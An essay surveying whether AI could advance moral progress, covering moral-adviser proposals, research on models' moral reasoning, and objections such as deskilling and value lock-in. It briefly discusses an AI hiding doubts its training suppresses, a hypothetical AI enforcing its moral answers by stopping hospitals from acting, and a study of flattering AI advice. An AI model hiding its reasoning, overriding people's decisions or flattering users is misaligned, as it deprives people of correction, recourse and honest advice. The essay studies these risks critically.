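Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a pseudonymous writer and former visiting scholar at Forethought, thinks people should hand over most high-stakes decisions to morally reflective AIs once those AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested. Such AIs would consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, he argues that handing over decisions in this way would be much better than locking in current values. It would protect moral progress from human forgetfulness and death,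 but the AIs would accumulate the ethical knowledge, and humans might understand no more about ethics than they do now.

### An adviser for each person

In 2018 the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an artificial moral adviser that would leave decisions to its user. They adapted the American philosopher Roderick Firth's idea of an ideal observer, a being that knows all the facts and judges without self-interest, passion or inconsistency. Their adviser would be just as consistent and dispassionate, but it would start from each user's own principles, whereas Firth's observer has one verdict for everybody.

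Suppose a woman who gave up meat because of how farmers treat pigs now needs a kidney and could receive one from a pig. An AI adviser could describe how the donor pigs live and point out that the heparin used to stop her blood from clotting during dialysis comes from pig intestines. It could then ask whether she objects to making pigs suffer for a meal or to using them at all. She might never have had to distinguish these objections before, and she would still make the decision herself.

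The adviser would reduce bias and inconsistency and supply facts the user lacked. It does not depend on moral realism, since its standard is what the user already values, but that standard also limits what it can do. A planter could have used such an adviser to run his plantation more consistently by his own principles. Some planters might have discovered that their principles condemned slavery, but others would have adjusted their principles instead. The adviser would also add little to what the next generation knows unless its users taught their children what they had learned.

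*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) defends a broader version of the idea. The group includes researchers from the leading AI developers Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They want AI to actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm, and they distinguish two ways of doing this. In the first, users authorise a system to bring their immediate actions into line with their deeper goals, as someone might ask it to help him keep a promise to drink less. In the second, a company or government defines those goals for them, which Laukkonen and colleagues reject as paternalism. They also deny that respecting users means satisfying every preference, however inappropriate. An adviser built on this principle would sometimes have to refuse the planter, but someone else would then have to decide when.

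### Whether more computing power would improve moral judgement

All four hopes assume that a more powerful AI would also be better at ethics. The American philosopher Marcus Arvan gives a reason to think so in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, starting with the problem of interpreting moral rules. If programmers define "harm" strictly as physical damage, a robot may refuse to pull a child roughly out of the path of a car. If they leave the definition open, the AI may find a loophole, like the computer in the film *I, Robot* that enslaves humanity to protect it. An AI that learns the meaning of moral rules from human behaviour is likely to steal and murder as some people do, but more effectively.

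Arvan argues that people solve this problem by imagining different pasts and futures, and by negotiating with one another over what a rule should mean. If a father tells his son to be honest and the boy then insults his grandmother's cooking, the father will explain that he meant something slightly different. Arvan thinks an AI with more processing power could use a similar process more reliably, and would then interpret moral rules better than people do "by our very own lights".

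This standard makes Arvan's argument independent of moral realism, and it suits an adviser or a system for extrapolating people's wishes better than a system for discovering moral truths. It also depends on who takes part in the negotiation. An AI in the ancient world that simulated every conversation among free citizens might have interpreted their rules perfectly without consulting slaves.

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, describe more exactly what extra computing power could achieve. They treat a moral decision as a calculation with two dimensions. Breadth is the number of people or groups, and relationships between them, that the decision-maker keeps track of. Depth is the number of steps ahead that she considers. In their simplest model,

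cost = αb + βbHᵖ

where b is breadth, H is depth, and the other letters are constants. If α, β and p all equal 1, a budget of 1,000 units is enough to follow 10 items for 99 steps or 100 items for 9 steps. Someone who extends her concern to more people must therefore look less far ahead, unless she gets a bigger budget. With 10,000 units she could follow all 100 items for 99 steps.

They illustrate this with a social network of five users. Two are extremists, two are moderates, and the fifth connects the two pairs. A moderator can sanction the extremists alone or the connecting user as well. A sanction immediately makes a user less polarised but also causes resentment, which spreads slowly through the network. The table gives each choice's score, and scores closer to zero are better.

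| Steps considered | Sanction extremists only | Sanction the connecting user too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks two steps ahead will sanction all three users, which scores about 0.32 lower in the long run than the better choice. Kanwal and colleagues call this difference moral regret, and they define moral progress as a fall in expected regret on a fixed budget. Progress can also come from a bigger budget, which better institutions or technology might provide. But looking further ahead does not help if the moderator puts the connecting user in the same category as the extremists, because she then has to treat all three alike and cannot make the better choice.

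On this account, people with the same values can disagree because one of them considers more people while another thinks further ahead. AI could reduce such disagreements by doing both, and it could pass on better methods of calculation. But Kanwal and colleagues assume a fixed moral objective and say they do not argue for any particular values. More computing power reduces errors in pursuing an objective but does not show that the objective is right. In their example, polarisation and disagreement count as bad by definition, so someone who thinks disagreement is healthy could accept every step of the calculation and still reject the result. A planner whose objective ignored pigs could have no moral regret about breeding them.

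### How well current models reason about ethics

People already rate AI's moral advice highly. In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, about 900 Americans rated advice on 50 dilemmas from *The Ethicist*, a New York Times advice column. On average, they found the advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than that of the columnist, Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher whose account of honour and the slave trade came up earlier.

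That is an impressive result against a distinguished philosopher, but it measures what people think of the advice. Raters can only judge by the moral views they already hold. The French grandmother who approved of breaking a protester on the wheel would probably have given high marks to an adviser who agreed with her. Raters may also reward a warm tone or a thorough answer. If a model gave advice that was right but that most people did not yet accept, raters would probably mark it down.

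Other researchers grade a model's moral reasoning instead of how popular it is. Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues collected 1,000 moral scenarios for MoReBench, a benchmark published in October 2025. For each scenario, experts listed what a good response should include or avoid, such as identifying who is affected or weighing a particular trade-off, producing more than 23,000 criteria in all. Many of the dilemmas have more than one defensible answer, so a model can score well whichever side it takes.

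Chiu and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its scores on tests of mathematics, coding and science reliably predicted how well it did on their benchmark. This counts against the simplest version of Arvan's argument, in which moral judgement improves automatically with processing power. It does not refute Arvan, because he was writing about AI that interprets rules as he thinks people do, and these models were not built that way. The benchmark also measures only whether a model's reasoning includes what present experts consider essential, and experts can overlook something essential, as a panel in 1750 might have done by not requiring any mention of slaves.

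Inconsistency is easier to detect, because nobody needs to know the right answer. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) gave moral dilemmas to several models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and compared their answers with those of Americans. The first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 people. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models' answers were more altruistic than people's, though it is easier to recommend generosity when someone else has to make the sacrifice. When breaking a moral rule would produce a better outcome, the models' answers favoured doing nothing more strongly than people's did.

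In a further study, Cheung and colleagues found that most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, while the 474 human participants did not. A model with this bias might advise a man against reporting his brother's tax fraud but, if he asked whether to keep quiet about it, advise against that too. Both biases appeared again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts, which the researchers also put to 491 people.

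These are serious faults in an adviser like Giubilini and Savulescu's, since consistency was one of its main attractions. Companies have released much more capable models since 2024, which may not have the same biases. Cheung and colleagues traced the biases to the additional training that turns a language model into a chatbot, so developers might be able to remove them by changing that training.

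To do so, developers would have to decide which tendencies are faults. Nobody would defend giving opposite advice when only the wording of a question changes. But many philosophers think causing harm is worse than allowing it, and they might regard a model's tendency to favour inaction as good judgement.

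## Objections to relying on AI for ethical answers

Developers need some way of checking moral answers before they can decide whether a model's reluctance to cause harm is a fault or good judgement. Mathematicians can check proofs by machine. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and released many of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them.

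If someone gave the same model 4,000 moral problems, nobody could check the answers this way. Even if the answers were right, people would have to accept them. People who relied on them might lose the ability to judge for themselves. A widely used AI might also keep today's values from changing.

### Ethics has no proof checker

Even in mathematics, formal checking is incomplete. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that only about 42 percent of the main results had a version in Lean. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. A Lean proof also does not show whether a result is important. But where a formal proof exists, mathematicians do not have to trust the model's reasoning.

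A computer could check the logic of a moral argument, as it can check a mathematical proof. Suppose an AI argues that it is wrong to cause serious suffering for a benefit people could get in another way, and that breeding pigs for their kidneys does this. It follows that the breeding is wrong. But a surgeon could accept the logic and deny that the first premise applies to pigs, and no program can settle whether it does. Mathematicians cannot prove their axioms either, but nearly all of them agree on which ones to use.

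In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2019) calls philosophy in a sense the opposite of mathematics. A proof settles a mathematical debate, but there may be no fixed number of arguments and replies that would settle every philosophical one. He compares philosophy to a machine that can change its earlier answers. The machine may eventually reach the right answer and keep it, but nobody watching can tell whether its current answer is final. An AI might judge breeding pigs for organs to be wrong after an hour's reasoning, acceptable after a day's and wrong again after a month's, and a hospital relying on it would not know when to act.

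Dai wants people to understand philosophical reasoning at least as well as they understand what mathematicians do. In his model, philosophers propose arguments, evaluate them, and gradually change how they do both as they learn from the debate. An AI could perhaps learn from examples how to evaluate arguments. Learning the other two parts would be much harder, because there are few examples of new arguments and nobody can observe how a philosopher's thinking changes. In June 2026, in Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, he was still discussing whether people must solve this problem before they can trust AI with crucial questions about the long-run future.

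Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful in *Can AI do philosophy?*, putting the odds at about 60 percent that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. Because people can recognise better philosophy than they can write, human philosophers could grade AIs on how well they reason. The best of those AIs could then grade the next generation, and so on.

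Bentham's Bulldog finds a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman more promising. Developers would train several AIs to reason differently, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. They would test the AIs on questions whose answers people can check, such as forecasts, and then put moral questions to the ones that did best. Bentham's Bulldog would also look for agreement between AIs built in different ways, as a sign that they had found the truth.

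These checks are useful but incomplete. If each generation of graders has a 95 percent chance of picking a real improvement, ten generations in a row will do so only about 60 percent of the time. Methods that work for forecasting may not work for ethics. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that reflection may only make an AI's beliefs consistent, so an AI that started from the wrong intuitions would still be wrong.

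Agreement among AIs is good evidence for an ethical answer only if they make their mistakes independently. Suppose five AIs each answer a fifth of yes-or-no moral questions wrongly. If their errors are independent, all five will be wrong together on about one question in 3,000. If half of each AI's errors are ones that all five learned from the same human writings, they will be wrong together on at least one question in ten.

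Training can also produce agreement. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* suggests that training an AI to hold human values may suppress any reasoning that casts doubt on them, or lead the AI to hide its doubts. In an interview published by Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog discusses the related danger that people will select against moral conclusions that seem weird to them and so lock in something mediocre. Most Europeans in 1750, for example, would have found it weird to conclude that every country should abolish slavery.

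Ethics has no proof checker, which is a reason to treat an AI's moral conclusion as an argument to examine. This doesn't make unaided human judgement preferable, since abolitionists had no such check either. An AI's mistakes also matter more than one person's, because a popular model can give the same bad advice to millions of people.

### People still have to accept the answer

Benedict XVI argued that people receive their moral inheritance as an appeal they can refuse, and the same would be true of an AI's answers. A hospital committee could read a flawless argument against breeding pigs for their kidneys and still order the kidneys.

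In the counting device, suppose an AI keeps a stored stock of 100 units perfectly intact. If people accept 30 percent of it, they hold 30 units:

held knowledge = share accepted × stored knowledge

Now suppose the AI's discoveries increase stored knowledge tenfold, to 1,000 units, but most of them are so unfamiliar that people accept only 5 percent of the total. Held knowledge then grows by only two thirds, to 50 units.

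Perfect storage would still speed up recovery after a lapse, as surviving books do.

A powerful enough AI could get around people's refusal by stopping hospitals from ordering the kidneys. People would then behave as if they held all 100 units while believing only 30, like Benedict's thief, who returns the wallet because a policeman has seized his arm. The pigs would be just as safe as if everyone had been persuaded. The objection must be that people might have no recourse against an AI, whereas citizens can campaign to repeal a law they dislike. It cannot be to compulsion as such, since people already use police to protect one another.

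Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who advises the Vatican on AI, objects even when people willingly hand their decisions to machines. He says in *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence* that giving machines decisions about life and liberty strips those decisions of their moral weight.

In *Technology and Dominance*, the third chapter of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV explains why he thinks a machine cannot be relied on for ethical answers. He writes in paragraph 99 that AI systems have no moral conscience. In his view, they make no real moral judgements, cannot grasp the ultimate meaning of a situation, are not responsible for the results of what they do, and have no inner experience of love or friendship. He also warns in paragraph 98 that any statement about AI may quickly become outdated.

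If Leo is right, an AI cannot share the blame with a doctor who follows its advice, but the advice may still be correct. A medical textbook has no conscience either, but a student can still learn from it that she must ask for a patient's consent.

AIs' lack of experience could be a more serious problem, because a mind that has never felt pain might not see why pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog replies that AIs will probably pick up human intuitions from their training data. If that is not enough, he thinks people should build conscious AIs to do the moral thinking. But *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) asks whether anyone should create something like consciousness in machines that people use as tools.

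In paragraph 107, Leo XIV adds that aligning AI with human values is not enough, because unless people can also discuss its ethical framework openly, those who control AI will impose their own moral vision as its "invisible infrastructure". This strengthens the objection from freedom, because people cannot refuse a moral view they do not notice. A patient who asks a chatbot about pig kidneys may think the answer is neutral, although a company's training decisions influenced how much it says about the pigs. Anthropic and OpenAI publish the principles they want their models to follow, so people can criticise them, but the public has no vote on them.

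The best reply to the objection from freedom is that people already accept expert advice freely. A patient who follows her surgeon's recommendation can ask for reasons or get a second opinion, and an AI can give reasons too. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, about 2,200 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with GPT-4 Turbo. On average, their belief fell by about a fifth, and the effect had not faded two months later. Giving people reasons can therefore lead them to accept more of the stored knowledge. But those conversations were about facts, and few participants stood to lose money by changing their minds, as a pig breeder would.

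### Losing the ability to judge

Even people who accept an AI's advice freely may become worse at judging for themselves. The philosopher Shannon Vallor called this moral deskilling in a 2015 article. When machines took over the work of skilled craftsmen, they had fewer chances to practise their skills and pass them on. Vallor argues that moral skills also depend on practice, and that practical wisdom requires them. One of her cases is robots that care for the sick and the old. A son who leaves his father's care to a robot has fewer chances to learn patience.

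People let others make moral decisions for them long before AI. *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster* (Kenward and Sinclair, 2021) points out that even some non-religious Jews ask rabbis to decide medical dilemmas for them. Chatbots are easier to consult, since they answer within seconds and a rabbi is not always available. Leo XIV warns in paragraph 100 that this ease can encourage people to rely on AI too much and weaken their judgement.

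Experiments show that AI advice influences people's moral judgement, often without their realising it. In a 2023 study, Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and received some answers for the sacrifice and others against it. They then showed each of 767 Americans one of these answers, along with a dilemma about either diverting a runaway trolley or pushing a stranger in front of it.

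People were more likely to approve of the sacrifice if they had read an argument for it. In the case of the stranger, the advice changed which answer the majority gave. The advice influenced people even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80 percent of participants said they would have given the same answer without it.

The same researchers later compared advice that included reasons with advice that gave only a verdict. Participants followed both about equally readily, whether they thought the advice came from ChatGPT or from a human moral adviser. This finding weakens the reply that AI can give reasons, because people who want to escape a dilemma may not use those reasons to reach their own conclusion.

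Chatbots can also make people less willing to admit fault. In two experiments with about 1,600 people, reported in 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues had participants consult either an AI that tended to take the user's side or one that did not. In one experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Those who got the flattering advice became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated that advice more highly and were more willing to use the AI again, which gives companies a commercial reason to offer it.

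Showing that people lose a moral skill would require following them for years, which none of these experiments did. The nearest evidence comes from medicine, where Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on four Polish clinics whose doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found a precancerous growth 28.4 percent of the time before the clinics adopted it and 22.4 percent afterwards. Other changes at the clinics may explain some of the fall. The finding is relevant to ethics because noticing what matters is also a large part of moral skill.

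How much skill people lose probably depends on the design of the AI. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues let nearly a thousand Turkish high school students practise mathematics with different versions of GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher in practice than students without AI, but 17 percent lower on a later exam that everyone took without AI. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers scored 127 percent higher in practice and did about as well on the exam as the students without AI.

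A moral adviser could work like the second chatbot, for instance by asking a manager what she thinks is fair before pointing out something she has missed. Vallor herself accepts that technology could improve moral skills. But people might not choose such an adviser over one that flatters them.

### Fixing today's values in place

Moral deskilling would make later moral progress less likely, and the values that engineers build into AI might do the same. Kenward and Sinclair call a machine moral if it represents human values and uses them to act or advise. A self-driving car that must choose between hitting three adults and hitting two children is a moral machine, but a fire alarm is not. Kenward and Sinclair argue that engineers who build moral machines face a dilemma.

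Engineers have a strong incentive to build the present moral consensus into AI systems, because people prefer systems whose moral judgments match their own. Doing so helps to entrench that consensus. But much moral progress has come from minorities who persuaded the majority by argument, example and self-sacrifice, and people who take their moral questions to AI may be less open to such minorities. Answers that endorse what most people do also make it easier for them to ignore their professed values. For example, such answers would reassure someone who worries about the climate but flies every month.

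Once such machines are common, they may be hard to change. Kenward and Sinclair compare them with English employment law, which still contains rules designed for masters and servants, partly because later laws relied on earlier ones.

If engineers encode more progressive values instead, they have to choose which ones, and nobody gave them that authority. People may also reject a machine's moral advice. They tend to resent anyone who seems to claim moral superiority and to discount the views of outsiders. A machine could seem both self-righteous and alien, and it cannot win people over by making a sacrifice. Hearing a distrusted outsider's argument can even strengthen the opposite opinion. Kenward and Sinclair admit that they know of no research testing whether people react this way to moral advice from machines.

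They propose a minimal test instead of defining progress fully. A change in values counts as progress if it leads people to act in ways that make catastrophic, large-scale suffering much less likely, without a corresponding increase in human rights violations. They think present values fail to prevent such suffering caused by damage to the climate and ecosystems, so even a short delay in moral progress could be very harmful.

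The case against encoding the consensus now looks stronger than the case against encoding progressive values. Krügel and colleagues found that people readily followed a chatbot's moral advice, and Americans rated GPT-4o's advice slightly above a well-known ethicist's. But nobody in these studies had to give anything up, so people might still resent a machine that told them to stop flying. If they only ignored the advice, moral progress would be no slower than before. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that people welcome AI advice most when it agrees with them, which is how a consensus becomes entrenched.

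Tiribelli's *Artificial Intelligence and Moral Progress* (2024) is about moral reasoning by society as a whole. Drawing on Buchanan and Powell, she lists conditions a society needs for many of its people to question the moral rules they live by: technology that spreads ideas, free speech, communications that no small group controls, contact with societies that live differently, and a habit of giving reasons instead of appealing to authority or tradition. She argues that the algorithms that choose what people see online undermine these conditions by surrounding people with others who think alike.

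The evidence for this effect is mixed. During the 2020 American election campaign, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues worked with Meta to show about 23,000 Facebook users roughly a third less content from like-minded sources. They found no measurable effect on political attitudes, but the three-month experiment may have been too short to reveal a slow change. Chatbots also raise a different problem, because if most people took their moral questions to a few companies' models, those companies would have the concentrated control that Tiribelli warns about.

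*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), by Tianyi Qiu, Zhonghao He and colleagues, describes how AI models could entrench a mistake without anyone intending it. Models learn from what people write, people adopt some of what the models tell them, and later models learn from those people. In the paper's mathematical version of this loop, people and an AI each treat the other's opinion as fresh evidence, and if they trust each other enough, they can all become certain of something false.

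Suppose 100 people each make one observation about how much farmed pigs suffer. An AI combines the observations, so its estimate should count as 100 observations. Each person then treats that estimate as new evidence, although it already includes her own observation, and becomes as confident as if she had made 101 observations. When the AI surveys them again and adds up their confidence, it treats its new estimate as resting on 10,100 observations, although people have made only 100. If farmers had shown all 100 people only the best barns, a few honest reports from other farms would hardly change anyone's mind.

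Qiu and colleagues tested the idea with simulations and about a million real conversations with OpenAI's models. They found sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of concepts in the conversations after OpenAI released new versions. This fits the hypothesis but is far from proving it. Different people may have started using the service, or the same people may have used it for different tasks. People can also discuss a narrower range of topics without sharing a false belief.

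### Building AI that follows moral change

AI does not have to keep the values of the year it was trained. In 2024 Qiu and another group of colleagues released ProgressGym, a set of tools for studying how AI could keep up with moral change. They used texts from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century to train 18 language models that represent the values of different periods. Researchers can use the models to test whether an AI keeps up with changing values, predicts the next change, and avoids the feedback loop that the lock-in hypothesis describes.

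One method extends past trends into the future, but a trend can lead in the wrong direction. Someone who had projected American law forward from 1920 might have predicted that every state would soon sterilise people it considered unfit. Historical texts are also a poor sample of past opinion, since most people in the thirteenth century could not write.

Later work has done more to define the problem than to solve it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a system that records only people's preferences cannot tell moral progress from arbitrary change. It would record that people once accepted slavery and now reject it, but not their reasons. The paper proposes that AI represent how values support one another, such as valuing honesty because it makes trust possible. It describes this approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few working examples.

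In October 2026, van Lier and colleagues still listed changing values among four reasons why nobody can fully align AI. They recommend making the remaining failures acceptable, much as a playground builder who cannot stop children from falling can give them a soft surface to land on. They consider a risk acceptable if it is limited, justified, and open to reassessment. The last condition offers the best protection against lock-in, because people can correct an AI with outdated values as long as they remain able and willing to change it.

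### How far the objections reach

The table shows how far each objection counts against each of the four hopes for AI.

| Objection | Discovering moral truths | Acting on extrapolated wishes | Long reflection | Personal adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can confirm the answer | Strong | Strong | Moderate, since people have time to find mistakes | Moderate, since the user can compare advice with her own principles |
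| People must freely accept it | Strong if the AI enforces its answers, otherwise weak | Strong | Weak unless people hand over decisions | Weak |
| People lose moral skill | Strong if they stop inquiring | Strong | Depends on how much reasoning they leave to AI | Depends on whether it gives hints or verdicts |
| Values become fixed | Strong if people treat the answers as final | Moderate, since the AI projects moral growth | Weak if people keep their options open | Moderate, since it starts from the user's present values |

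These objections apply most strongly to an AI that decides for everyone, because its mistakes take effect before people can examine them. They apply least to an adviser that helps people reason, though it could still reinforce a user's existing values. To counter this, the woman waiting for a kidney can ask it for the best case against her view and discuss the answer with someone who disagrees.
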